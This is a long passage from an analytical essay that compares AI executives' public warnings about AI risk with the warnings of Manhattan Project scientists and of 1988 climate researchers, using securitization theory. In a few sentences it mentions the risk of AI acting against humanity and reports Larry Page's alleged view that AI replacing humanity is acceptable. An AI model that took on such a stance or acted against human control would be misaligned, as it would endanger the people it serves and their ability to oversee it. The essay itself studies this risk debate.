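| Amodei's essay, January 2026 | Loss of control, misuse, seizure of power, economic and indirect harm | Humanity, democracies, workers | Perhaps one to two years | None, but "good" odds of success | Disclosure laws, a chip ban, taxes | Policymakers, companies and citizens |

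None of the five contains a numerical probability, but leaders have been more willing to give numbers when speaking. Amodei told a conference in September 2025 that he saw a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", a phrase that could cover extinction, dictatorship or outcomes in between.

Harms short of extinction are easier to discuss with a government, because ministries for employment, policing and defence already exist. There is also more evidence for them, so a speaker who moves from extinction to bioweapons or jobs may be describing the nearest risks. But listeners can come away with a different warning from the one the speaker intended. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* summarised Amodei's essay as a warning of "civilization-level damage" and listed job losses first among its specific warnings. Amodei had put the danger of AI acting against humanity first, but he called it "autonomy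 risks", which sounds like a routine business problem.

Even the leaders who gave the starkest warnings asked for measures such as an agency, a law or a research budget, none of which is extraordinary in the Copenhagen School's sense. Stopping development is the obvious candidate for an extraordinary measure. In his January essay, Amodei called stopping, or even substantially slowing, "fundamentally untenable", though he took up the question of a slowdown again that September.

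### The argument for building it anyway

When Altman and Musk founded OpenAI, they planned to spread the technology widely. In an interview excerpted in Elektor Magazine's *OpenAI*, Altman said that AI should be freely available to everyone rather than belong to a single entity vastly more powerful than any human. *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, answered with a parable about how sharing a technology to prevent a monopoly multiplies the chances of an accident. In the parable, someone can build a cheap atomic device that blows up half the world unless its builder gets everything right. The elites send instructions to every household to stop any one country from monopolising it, and everyone is dead within a week.

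Frontier companies now more often argue that careful developers should be at the front. The first premise is that somebody will build powerful AI whatever one company does. Amodei writes that the recipe is so simple that if one company held back, others would get there "nearly as fast". The second premise is that a collective halt would not work, because if all the companies in democracies stopped, authoritarian states would carry on and nobody could make them stop.

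It must also matter who leads. Altman assumed this in 2015, when he wrote that good regulation would slow down "the bad guys" and speed up the good ones. The leading company can study the most capable models, show competitors that precautions are affordable, and speak to lawmakers with some authority. As an example, Amodei cites Anthropic's filters that block answers about biological weapons. On some models they account for close to 5% of the cost of running the system, and some other companies have adopted similar ones.

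The remaining premises are about the company itself. It has to be more careful than whoever would take its place, and stay that way under commercial pressure, which Amodei expects to grow. Its presence also must not add more risk by speeding up the race than its caution removes. This last premise is the hardest to check, and Amodei does not try to estimate it. The history is not encouraging, because people worried about AI have repeatedly added competitors to the field. Altman and Musk set up OpenAI because they were worried about who would control AI, former OpenAI staff including Amodei founded Anthropic with a stronger emphasis on safety, and Musk later started xAI.

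The main objection is that every rival can reason the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three companies are deciding whether to build. Each believes the risk of catastrophe is 20% if only the other two build, and 18% if it joins them and makes the field a little more careful. Each company reasons correctly about its own choice, so all three build and the risk is 18%. If none of them had built, it might have been 2%. The real situation could be worse, because every company may think it is the most careful, and at most one can be right.

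Amodei's answer is that the 2% is not achievable, because China would not stop. The main disagreement is therefore about a factual question, which is what states would accept and could verify. He is generally sceptical of international cooperation on AI, but sees some chance of it on biological weapons, since dictatorships do not want bioterrorist attacks either. They presumably also do not want an AI that nobody can control, so one might ask why he is less hopeful about cooperation to prevent that. He would probably answer that AI, unlike a plague, offers money and military power.

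The argument for building is weaker within democracies, because governments there can bind every company at once. Amodei accepts this for the filters, describing a prisoner's dilemma in which each company saves money by removing them and concluding that voluntary action by one company cannot solve it. The same logic applies to the speed of development, and he proposes a common legal framework for the race between companies in democracies. Anyone who relies on the argument for building has good reason to want such a framework, since they are conceding that the company cannot be much more careful than its rivals without falling behind.

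### Executives who reject the warnings

The industry was already divided when Musk spoke at MIT. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook (now Meta), invited him to dinner in 2014 and tried to persuade him to tone down his warnings. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like his would harm the world. His behavior closely resembled that of the polluting company in the Copenhagen School's example.

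In 2016, Zuckerberg was asked whether the fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, and he answered "more hysterical". By April 2024 he was more careful, and said only that nothing the field was working on for the next year came close to posing existential risks. Both answers are desecuritizing speech. The second is much easier to defend, but it covers only the next year's models, so it has to be made again for each new generation.

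Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train large AI models. He told *The New Yorker* in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology: "I know how it works, so there's nothing there." He said it was no different from how microwaves work. The comparison makes AI sound ordinary, but it is a poor argument, because developers know how they train a model and still cannot reliably predict what it will do. Huang seems to have had some doubts himself, because the same profile reports that he told an audience no AI should be able to learn without a human in the loop.

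Yann LeCun, a prominent researcher, has made the most technical argument against these warnings. Amodei, who disagrees with him, summarises his view as being that models will do what people train them to do, so a murderous AI is as absurd as a murderous robot vacuum cleaner. In June 2023 LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the BBC that fears of AI threatening humanity were "preposterously ridiculous", and that people won't build a system if they realise it is unsafe. The leaders who warn of extinction would reply that somebody will build it anyway. LeCun has also accused them of spreading fear to shape regulation in their own favour.

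Larry Page, one of Google's founders, reportedly objects on different grounds. People who have heard him in private say he accepts that AI might replace humanity, but regards this as the next step in evolution and calls the effort to prevent it "speciesist". Page has not defended this view in public, so the evidence is second-hand. If the reports are right, he disputes the assumption, shared by every other speaker here, that humanity has a special claim to survive.

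## The atomic scientists' warnings

Like AI executives today, scientists on the Manhattan Project, the secret American effort to make an atomic bomb, warned about the technology they were building. In 1945, they told their government that the bomb would start an arms race and put every large city in danger. Some of what they asked for became law, but they did not get what they wanted most, international control of the bomb.

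### Before Hiroshima

One of the earliest warnings came from the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and President Franklin Roosevelt that August. He wanted the United States to tell the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb project and open talks on "international control", which meant regulating atomic energy by treaty or through an international body. Bohr thought he had made an impact on Roosevelt. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the period's lessons for AI governance, he had mainly made Roosevelt suspect that he might be a security risk.

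On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised President Truman on the bomb, concluded that the United States should use it against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017) describes how scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory reacted to the news by forming their own committee under James Franck, a Nobel laureate. Chicago's main task had been to prove that a chain reaction and plutonium production would work. Arms Control Wonk's *The Franck Report* (2011) points out that once this was done, the laboratory's staff had more time for second thoughts than their colleagues at Los Alamos.

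Franck, Hughes and colleagues finished *The Franck Report* (1945) on 11 June, five weeks before the first test of an atomic bomb. They wrote that they did "not presume to speak authoritatively on problems of national and international policy", but they spoke up because they knew of a grave danger that the rest of mankind had not heard about.

They considered how the United States might protect itself without a treaty and rejected nearly every option. Secrecy would fail within a few years, because foreign physicists already knew the basic science. Cornering the world's uranium would fail because a country as large as the Soviet Union almost certainly had some. Having the most bombs would not help much, since an enemy who feared being outgunned would be tempted to strike first and could hide bombs in American cities in advance. The only alternative to international control they could think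 of was to scatter the country's industry and city-dwellers so widely that no area of 500 square miles was worth attacking. This proposal closely fits the Copenhagen School's idea of an extraordinary measure.

The committee therefore advised against using the bomb on Japan without warning, because other countries would then not trust the United States when it proposed a ban. It preferred to show the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island, so that America could tell the world, "You see what weapon we had but did not use." If officials thought a treaty was hopeless, the committee advised against even an early demonstration, because it would start the arms race sooner.

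Franck and his colleagues feared "total mutual destruction" among nations, but they did not warn of extinction, and they thought that Russia and China could survive a nuclear attack. They forecast the arms race well. They expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

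The Interim Committee's own scientific panel consisted of Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence, Arthur Compton and Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos. In the *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee*, they wrote that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Like the Chicago group, they claimed no special competence in politics. Officials could therefore find distinguished physicists on both sides, and expertise alone gave them no reason to prefer the Chicago group's view. The Chicago report so angered the project's authorities that they censored every copy in ink, changing "million" to "thousand" in a comparison of the bomb with earlier weapons and blotting out one sentence.

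Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, then tried to reach President Truman. According to Mitchell's *The First Nuclear Protest*, Szilard's first draft of a petition, dated 3 July, called atomic bombs "a means for the ruthless annihilation of cities" and asked Truman not to use them in the current phase of the war. The weaker final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), accepted that the United States might be forced to use the bomb, but only after publishing its surrender terms and giving Japan a chance to accept them. Seventy people signed, including the physicist Eugene Wigner, laboratory technicians and a woman whose job title was "computer".

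Neither Truman nor his secretary of war saw the petition before Hiroshima, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's page on the *Szilard Petition*. The Army controlled the signers' access to Truman, and they could not go to the newspapers instead because the Espionage Act made it a crime to reveal the project.

### The campaign for civilian control

After Hiroshima the scientists could speak in public, and Americans wanted to hear from them. They first opposed the May–Johnson bill, which the War Department had drafted. It would have given a commission, possibly led by military officers, sweeping powers over atomic research, and set penalties of prison and fines of up to $100,000 for breaking its security rules.

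The project's leaders mostly accepted the bill. The senior science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant testified for it, and Oppenheimer thought it acceptable, with some misgivings, according to Atomic Archive's *The May-Johnson Bill*. Many of the scientists below them did not accept it. When the House held only one day of hearings, Szilard and others went to Washington, lobbied members of Congress and got a second day. The League of Women Voters and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a large trade union federation, backed them, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The scientists formed what became the Federation of American Scientists, with a small office and one secretary. The federation's *Our History* puts membership at nearly 2,500 by 1948, but only "some thirty-odd scientists" went to Washington in the last three months of 1945, according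 to the historian Jessica Wang, quoted by Zaidi and Dafoe.

These few dozen people had a large effect. By the end of the year Truman had withdrawn his support for the May–Johnson bill, and Senator Brien McMahon had introduced one that put civilians in charge. The scientists were defending their own working conditions as well as world peace. Szilard and a colleague testified that the May–Johnson bill would keep young people out of the field, and its penalties would have applied to the scientists themselves.

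In February 1946 the press reported a Soviet spy ring in Canada. Wellerstein (2013) says in *Liminal 1946* that General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, leaked the story to damage the opponents of secrecy. Zaidi and Dafoe are less sure and say it may have come from the FBI or the Justice Department. The story gave Congress a threat that anyone could understand without knowing physics. Over the next few months, Congress gave the military a liaison committee, required FBI investigations of everyone with access to a new category of secrets called "restricted data", and made death the maximum penalty for betraying those secrets.

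Truman signed the resulting Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. The scientists won civilian control, and a five-member Atomic Energy Commission took over from the Army. But the Act threatened far worse punishments for breaching secrecy than the bill they had defeated. The National WWII Museum concludes that the scientists succeeded in their broader mission and that restrictions on sharing knowledge were relaxed. On secrecy, Wellerstein's description of the law as half open and half restrictive is more accurate.

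### The Baruch Plan

The scientists cared even more about international control, and for a few months it was American policy. In January 1946 the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, one of its senior officials. The committee relied on consultants led by David Lilienthal, a public administrator. Oppenheimer taught the other consultants the physics and wrote much of the report they produced in March.

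The Acheson–Lilienthal report held that inspectors could not catch every cheat if countries kept their own dangerous facilities. It therefore proposed that an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations should own the world's uranium and carry out all work that could lead to a bomb. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would gain a decisive advantage if the arrangement collapsed. Countries could still run power stations on "denatured" fuel, in the hope that it would be very hard to turn into a weapon. That hope was misplaced, and other scientists criticised it almost at once.

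Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who knew little about the subject, to present the plan, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. On 14 June Baruch told the United Nations that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead", a very clear example of a macrosecuritizing move. Lewis-Jones uses the line as an epigraph in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*. By then Baruch had changed the plan. He wanted to abolish the Security Council veto in atomic matters and to punish violators swiftly, possibly with atomic weapons. He also wanted a survey of Soviet uranium at the outset, before the United States gave up anything comparable.

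The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered within days with a plan that was just as one-sided. Under it, the United States would destroy its bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect, and each country would police itself. In July the United States exploded two more bombs at Bikini Atoll in front of the world's press. When the United Nations commission voted on the Baruch Plan in December, ten members supported it, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet agreement.

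Oppenheimer thought that Baruch's changes had wrecked the plan. Wellerstein is kinder to Baruch, because later attempts at arms control have run into the same questions about inspection and punishment. Zaidi and Dafoe think that the effort would have failed under almost any plan. Stalin was committed to building a bomb and would not admit foreign inspectors, and many American officials liked having a monopoly. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have seemed intolerably dangerous to the Soviets. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. Their argument is persuasive, although Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that historians know much less about the Soviet side.

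Secrecy also weakened the scientists' case in Washington. Groves believed that the Soviet Union lacked the uranium and the industry to build a bomb for many years. Bush, Conant and Szilard disagreed, but Groves's secrecy rules kept them from arguing the point properly, and people trusted Groves because they assumed he knew the most secrets. Truman accepted his view and, expecting a long monopoly, had little reason to give it up. The public was also hard to persuade. In September 1945 about 70% of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, even though 90% thought that other countries would soon have it.

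The scientists had also used up much of their energy on domestic policy. Barton Bernstein, another historian cited by Zaidi and Dafoe, found that in 1946 they put far more thought into civilian control at home than into American plans for international control. This is understandable, because Congress could settle the domestic question by passing a law, and a few dozen knowledgeable people could influence that, but they had no comparable way to influence Stalin. Officials had accepted that the bomb was extremely dangerous, but most concluded that the United States should guard its secrets and build more bombs. The United States had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947, and by 1959 the world had more than 10,000.

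### The Doomsday Clock

The movement's best-known creation is a drawing of a clock on which midnight stands for catastrophe. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine that veterans of the Manhattan Project had started in 1945, introduced it in 1947, set at seven minutes to midnight. From 1953 to 1959, after the first hydrogen bomb tests, it stood at two minutes. In January 2026 the magazine's Science and Security Board moved it to 85 seconds, the closest setting yet (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *It is now 85 seconds to midnight*, 2026). The board, which consults sponsors including eight Nobel laureates, now considers climate change, biological threats and AI as well as nuclear war.

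*A Timely Prophet?* (Vuori 2010) treats moving the Clock's hand closer to midnight as a securitizing move, and moving it back, as the scientists did at the end of the Cold War, as a desecuritizing one. In both cases the referent object is the whole world. Vuori distinguishes the written argument, which appeals to reason, from the image, which appeals to emotion. He thinks an image can help or hinder such a move, but doubts that one could securitize an issue by itself unless institutions already treated it as a question of security.

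The Clock has kept a warning in circulation for almost eighty years, which no speech or petition could have done. Its weakness is that the minutes do not measure anything. In 2017 the board moved the hand by half a minute, less than ever before, because Donald Trump had been president for only a few days, according to a statement quoted by the World Economic Forum (2017). That political judgement may well be sensible, but nobody can check it as they could check a forecast of when the Soviet Union would have a bomb.

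People also find it hard to act on a permanent emergency. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a summary of *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in*, cites surveys in which many Americans and Russians thought nuclear war had a sizeable chance of killing them. Most still did not name it among their country's biggest problems. Some saw it as a worry for the distant future, and some felt they could do nothing about it.

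### What warning cost them

Scientists who spoke out took personal risks. The FBI was following Szilard by July 1945, and Groves asked Churchill's science adviser how to deal with him. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, found two official lists that sorted its signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often recorded when they had left the project. He infers that officials used the lists to retaliate, which seems reasonable, though the lists do not show what happened to each person.

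Oppenheimer is a famous but awkward example of a scientist punished for warning. In 1945 he supported using the bomb and accepted the May–Johnson bill. That October he told Truman that he had blood on his hands. Truman later called him a "cry-baby scientist" and kept him away from policymaking, although he remained an influential adviser on technical matters. After the war he opposed developing the hydrogen bomb. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that the scientists had campaigned for, revoked his security clearance, which ended his role as a government adviser.

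People still argue about why the Atomic Energy Commission revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance in 1954. The commission cited defects in his character and his left-wing associations. He had also admitted lying to security officers during the war about an approach on behalf of Soviet intelligence, which was stronger evidence against him than his opinions. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Oppenheimer's security clearance* says the ruling had nothing to do with mishandled secrets, and links it to his politics and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. In December 2022 the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, cancelled the decision. The Department of Energy's *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* (2022) said the process was flawed and broke the commission's own regulations. Whitcomb (2022) reported for Reuters that her order suggested Oppenheimer's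 views on the hydrogen bomb and proliferation had led to the revocation.

The faults in Oppenheimer's security hearing are well established. The motive is harder to prove, because the men behind it disliked his past, his manner and his advice. His past and manner probably came to matter because of his advice on the hydrogen bomb, since the government had known about most of his associations when it put him in charge of Los Alamos.

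### Builders who warn, then and now

The atomic scientists had built the bomb they warned about, so building AI cannot by itself discredit an executive's warning. Their reasons for building it were also similar to the executives'. Franck and his colleagues expected readers to ask why the people who had started the project were reluctant to use the bomb, and they answered that they had feared Germany would get it first. That fear was reasonable in wartime, but the German project had not progressed far, which shows how badly people can misjudge a rival whose work they cannot see. Germany's surrender gave the scientists a moment to reconsider, but a commercial race has no equivalent event.

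The Army owned the atomic bombs, whereas AI executives run the companies that own the models. The petition told Truman that the decision to use the bombs was his, and Oppenheimer's panel likewise wrote that scientists had "no proprietary rights" in atomic energy. The scientists were also paid differently, drawing salaries and holding no shares that would rise if the government ordered more bombs. They gained prestige and wanted freedom and money for research, but unlike AI executives, they did not need customers or investors.

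The scientists also objected too late to stop the work. Even if all seventy signers had resigned in July 1945, the Army would almost certainly still have had its bombs. Petitioning the president was about the most they could do, whereas an AI executive can also hold back a model.

Whether the atomic scientists had more proof of the danger than people who warn about AI depends on the date. Franck's committee wrote before any bomb had exploded and relied on theory, much as people who warn about AI do now. Hiroshima then proved that the weapon worked, and the scientists' influence was greatest in the months that followed. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the dangers of AI are harder to see and can sound far-fetched, and that there may be no comparable disaster before governments have to decide. But Hiroshima also showed governments how useful the bomb was, which made them less willing to give it up.

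The executives warned earlier. Most of the scientists objected when the bomb was nearly finished or already used, whereas Altman published his warning about superhuman AI in the year he helped to found OpenAI. His early warning left more time to act, but it also means that he already feared the technology when he started the company. Szilard is the closest match among the physicists. He lobbied the American government in 1939 to start work on a bomb, and in 1945 he collected signatures against using it.

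## The climate researchers' warnings

Unlike the atomic scientists, climate researchers had not created what they warned about, and they had no way to withhold it. In 1988 they still got governments to take up the greenhouse effect, which scientists had known about since the nineteenth century.

### Hansen and Toronto

On 23 June 1988, during the hottest and driest American summer since the 1930s, James Hansen testified before a Senate committee. He directed a NASA institute in New York that built computer models of the climate. According to the transcript, Hansen's *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change* (1988), he told the senators that the Earth was warmer than at any time since instrumental records began, and that he could attribute the warming to the greenhouse effect with "a high degree of confidence". He also thought the effect was already making heat waves more likely. By his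 definition of "hot", the chance of a hot summer in Washington had been 33% between 1950 and 1980, and he used his model to estimate a chance of 55% to 70% for the 1990s.

Many people read more into Hansen's most famous figure, 99%, than he had claimed. It was his confidence that the warming trend was real, since he put the probability of such a large warming happening by chance at about 1%. He gave no percentage for its cause. A report in the Daily Herald (1988) nevertheless told readers there was only a 1% chance he was wrong to blame man-made gases. Twenty years later, Columbia Magazine's *Hansen to Congress* described him in much the same way. Hansen had also warned the senators against blaming any specific drought on the greenhouse effect. In his opening statement he asked only for better models and more observations, not for a cut in emissions. He was blunter with reporters afterwards,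 telling them it was "time to stop waffling".

Four days later the World Conference on the Changing Atmosphere (1988) opened in Toronto. The United Nations' *The Changing Atmosphere* (1988) lists scientists, lawyers, industrialists, government ministers, and the prime ministers of Canada and Norway among the 300 or so participants, who came from 46 countries. In their closing statement they called humanity's treatment of the atmosphere an uncontrolled experiment whose consequences "could be second only to a global nuclear war".

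That comparison covered acid rain and damage to the ozone layer as well as warming. The delegates listed dangers to food, water, health and peace, and the loss of species "upon which human survival depends", but they did not write that humanity might die out. It is still an open question whether the ranking was right. Kemp starts from that question in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* and notes that, by recent estimates, a full-scale nuclear war could cause more than five billion casualties.

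The people who signed the one-sentence statement on AI in 2023 also compared their danger to nuclear war, but the Toronto delegates were much more specific. They expected 1.5 to 4.5°C of warming before the middle of the 21st century. They wanted the world to cut its carbon dioxide emissions to 20% below the 1988 level by 2005, and admitted that stabilising the atmosphere would take cuts of more than 50%. They also asked for an international convention and a fund partly financed by a levy on fossil fuels in industrialised countries. A government could accept or reject these requests, and anyone could later check whether it had met them. They were still requests for ordinary political measures, like the agencies and laws that AI leaders have requested.

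### Influence through uncertainty

Allan (2017), in *Second Only to Nuclear War*, argues that the main estimate of warming had hardly changed by the time governments took up the issue in 1988. In 1979 a National Academy of Sciences group under Jules Charney concluded that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the Earth by 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relied on the same range in 1983, and so did the delegates at Toronto. Allan therefore disputes the usual explanation that governments acted in 1988, and not earlier, because scientists had reduced the uncertainty until politicians knew what to expect.

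Climate science had improved by 1985, when researchers at a meeting in Villach, Austria, reported that methane and other gases accounted for about half of the existing warming, so the equivalent of a doubling of carbon dioxide could come as early as 2030. This alarmed the scientists, who realised they or their children might live to see significant warming, but the press took little notice.

According to Allan, the important change was in how scientists presented what they did not know. Two American reports in 1983 had considered similar uncertainties and reached opposite conclusions. The economist Thomas Schelling, writing for a National Academy committee, saw no need for urgent action, because people had always adapted to new climates and their technology would keep improving. The EPA report said that unanticipated changes could be "catastrophic" and called any attempt to compare the costs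 of prevention and adaptation "little more than guesswork". Allan argues that more data would not have settled this dispute, because the two sides disagreed about how far humans can master nature.

At Toronto the delegates sided with the EPA and made uncertainty about the future the main reason to act. They also borrowed from Cold War arguments, particularly about "nuclear winter". Carl Sagan and other scientists had warned a few years earlier that a nuclear war would darken and cool the Earth so badly that there was "a real danger of the extinction of humanity". Allan concludes that scientists gained influence by *heightening* uncertainty. An open-ended danger frightens governments and makes them depend on the people who can explain it.

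He has good evidence for the wording and how it spread. A European Commission report quoted the Toronto statement at length, and that September Margaret Thatcher also spoke of an "experiment" with the climate. He has a harder time showing that the wording influenced governments, because the heat, the drought and Hansen's testimony all came in the same few weeks. Hansen's 99% also doesn't fit the argument well, since it made headlines by sounding certain. The two messages probably worked together, as Hansen gave people confidence that the warming had begun and the Toronto delegates made them afraid of where it might end.

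AI leaders who warn of extinction rely more on fear of an unknown future than climate researchers did. They can point to worrying laboratory tests, but they have no equivalent of a century of temperature records. Allan's argument also suggests that when governments feel they need an explanation, the people who can provide one benefit. In 1988 governments could turn to universities and their own agencies, whereas many of the people who know frontier AI best work for the AI companies.

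### The panel and its line-by-line approval

The Reagan administration's Department of Energy dismissed the Villach report as inadequate because government officials had not prepared it. Officials wanted more control over the science, so the administration backed a new scientific body led by representatives of governments. The United Nations General Assembly endorsed this body, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), in December 1988, and it went on to make the science hard to dismiss.

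The panel's authors assess published research and do none of their own for the panel. Under the IPCC's procedures (2018), their drafts go through two rounds of review, first by experts and then by governments and experts together. Delegates from the member governments then go through the summary for policymakers line by line with the scientists and approve it. Governments only have to accept that the underlying chapters give a "comprehensive, objective and balanced view", according to an IPCC fact sheet (2024). Authors may afterwards change a chapter only to make it consistent with the summary or to correct grammar and other minor points.

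This gives governments a share in the findings, which *Governmental Approval* (De Pryck and Hulme, 2022) describes as a key part of the panel's perceived success. A minister whose delegation has agreed to a sentence cannot easily dismiss it as the opinion of activists. But governments with something to lose can also weaken the text. According to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*, delegates from 195 nations spent a week on the summary released in March 2023, and the United States, China and Saudi Arabia were among those that softened it.

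The panel also seems to pay too little attention to the worst outcomes. According to *Existential Change*, a book chapter on catastrophic climate change, researchers searched the panel's reports by computer and found that they mention warming of at least 3°C less often than its likelihood would justify. A similar panel on AI might give governments a sounder account of most of the risks but still have trouble agreeing on a sentence about extinction, the worst of them.

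The panel's authority rests on work that outsiders can check. Charles Keeling began accurate measurements of carbon dioxide in 1958, and other scientists could repeat them with their own instruments. Research groups in several countries built competing climate models. Hansen showed the senators maps of projected temperatures up to 2029, so later researchers could compare his forecasts with recorded temperatures. Someone who thought Hansen was careless or seeking attention would still have had to explain the other researchers' results.

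Climate researchers could measure the atmosphere without any company's cooperation, but much of the comparable evidence about AI is inside the companies. Most listeners therefore cannot check a chief executive's claim that next year's model may be dangerous. Outside evaluators, including the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and METR, a non-profit research group, have begun to fill this gap by testing frontier models, sometimes before release. Their access usually depends on the companies' cooperation.

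The International AI Safety Report is the nearest thing to an IPCC assessment for AI. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and its first full edition appeared in January 2025 with the backing of about 30 countries. Around a hundred experts contributed to that edition, which assessed existing research much as the climate panel does. Governments nominate people to an advisory panel but do not approve the text line by line. The writers can therefore work faster and keep their conclusions intact, but no government has committed itself to those conclusions.

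### Researchers with large houses

Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber tested how much an audience minds if climate researchers do not act on their own warnings. Indiana University's *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible* (2016) describes their first online surveys, in which Americans imagined attending a talk by a leading climate researcher who advised them to fly less and use less energy at home. The researcher lost credibility if participants learned that he or she had a large carbon footprint. Wasting energy at home reduced credibility more than flying often did, and buying carbon offsets restored only part of the lost credibility.

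Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019), in *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support*, then studied support for public policies. They recruited 3,646 Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read one of 12 versions of a story in which a researcher recommended one of six policies, such as a carbon tax or more nuclear power. He then told a questioner that he had either a modest home with a low energy bill or a large home with a high one. On a credibility scale from −1 to +1, he averaged +0.51 with the modest home and +0.07 with the large one. Support for his policy fell much less, by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale. Support for renewable energy, which most participants liked anyway, did not clearly fall.

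The large drop in credibility is partly built into the scale, which combines six statements. One is that the researcher's behaviour is consistent with his advice, and asking participants about that is almost the same as asking whether they had read the story. A move from strong agreement to strong disagreement on that statement alone would lower the score by 0.33, and the whole gap was 0.44. The smaller change in policy support is a better measure of the effect of hypocrisy.

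Attari and colleagues also report that 69 of the 81 participants who found the researcher most credible supported his carbon tax, compared with 4 of the 34 who found him least credible. These figures are weaker evidence that credibility increases support than they seem, because people who already dislike a carbon tax have a reason to distrust anyone who proposes one.

Researchers can apparently regain lost credibility. In another experiment, with 1,772 participants, researchers who had cut their flying or home energy use were about as credible as those who had always had low footprints. *Credibility, communication, and climate change* (Sparkman and Attari, 2020) compared a scientist with a neighbour, using answers from 2,204 people. The scientist scored 0.56 with a fairly green lifestyle and 0.18 with a wasteful one, while the neighbour's score fell from 0.59 to 0.31. People seem to hold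 experts to a higher standard but do not demand perfection, since an expert who never flew or ate meat did no better than one who had cut down.

Judging from these results, AI executives probably lose some credibility by building what they warn about. How much they lose is harder to say, because nobody in the experiments made money from the hazard. Heating a researcher's home adds almost nothing to global warming and gives the researcher no reason to exaggerate it. An executive's company may be one of the main sources of the danger, and listeners may suspect a commercial motive as well as hypocrisy, so the loss could well be greater.

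Executives can also argue that somebody else would build the technology anyway, and some listeners will accept that excuse. The researcher with the large house has no similar defence. Attari and colleagues chose home energy for their policy experiment partly because many participants might excuse flying as something the job required. The researcher was also telling people to save energy while wasting it himself, whereas an executive is usually asking for a rule that would bind every company. An executive can reasonably ask for such a rule without first adopting it alone.

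The finding about reform suggests that an executive who delayed or withheld a model might win back some trust without giving up the business. But outsiders would find such a decision harder to judge than a climate researcher's smaller house, because companies also delay products for commercial reasons. The participants were ordinary internet users, more liberal than Americans in general. Indiana University notes that nobody yet knew whether a scientist's private behaviour affects lawmakers.

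### Grants and attention

Critics have long accused climate researchers of self-interest, because an alarming problem brings grants and publicity. The accusation is partly true. Hansen ended his testimony by calling for better models and observations, and the Toronto delegates asked for more money for climate research and for environmental organisations. Michael Oppenheimer, an atmospheric physicist at the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaigning group, helped draft their statement. He had spoken for the group at the same hearing as Hansen (Oppenheimer, 1988, *Testimony of Dr. Michael Oppenheimer*). After 1988 the number of papers on climate change rose steeply.

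The best reply to the charge that climate researchers exaggerated to raise money is that not all their incentives favored exaggeration. Doubt about a problem attracts research money as well as alarm does, and a scientist who could show that warming was harmless would have become famous and easily found sponsors. Oil companies' own scientists, whose employers would have preferred a different answer, privately reached similar conclusions. As the field grew, more people could catch mistakes, and agreement among them increased. The IPCC's reports have also tended to neglect extreme warming, which one would expect them to dwell on if researchers had been exaggerating for money.

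Campaigning does not necessarily make a scientist less believable. In *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026) showed Dutch readers a text about making gardens greener. They found that advocacy could raise the scientist's average credibility, although it did not make more readers feel called to act. Gardens are much less divisive than carbon taxes, so this result may not hold for harder political questions.

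An AI executive's shares become more valuable as the company builds and sells more powerful AI, whereas a climate researcher's grant pays for studying the danger and does not grow when people burn more coal. Scientists can also more easily separate their views from their employer's. Hansen told another Senate committee in *Climate Surprises* (1989) that his views were scientific conclusions and "not necessarily NASA policy". A chief executive who said the same about the company would not be very convincing.

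### What followed from 1988

The warnings of 1988 put climate change on governments' agendas. Within weeks, members of Congress sponsored bills to regulate carbon dioxide. By 1990 the European Commission had committed to stabilising emissions at that year's level by 2000. In 1992 governments agreed the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, under which they still negotiate.

No emergency measures followed. The convention aimed to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate and to keep any change slow enough for ecosystems to adapt. The world missed the Toronto target by a wide margin, and carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by about a third between 1988 and 2005. The Toronto statement therefore failed as a securitizing move, but it brought climate change into ordinary politics, where Wæver thought most problems belonged.

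Allan doubts that describing climate change as a threat to survival will work any better in future. A sense of emergency is hard to keep up when the worst consequences are decades away, and he suggests that campaigners put more effort into showing people what a solution would look like. AI leaders who expect very powerful systems within a few years have less of this problem. But if those years pass without a disaster, people may stop listening.

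Distance in time cannot be the whole explanation, because the Toronto delegates also asked governments to eliminate nearly all emissions of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by 2000. That damage was gradual too, yet industrialised countries had ended most production by 1996. Only a few companies made the chemicals, and they could sell substitutes, whereas almost every household and business used fossil fuels. Frontier AI also comes from a few companies, but they have no safer substitute to sell.

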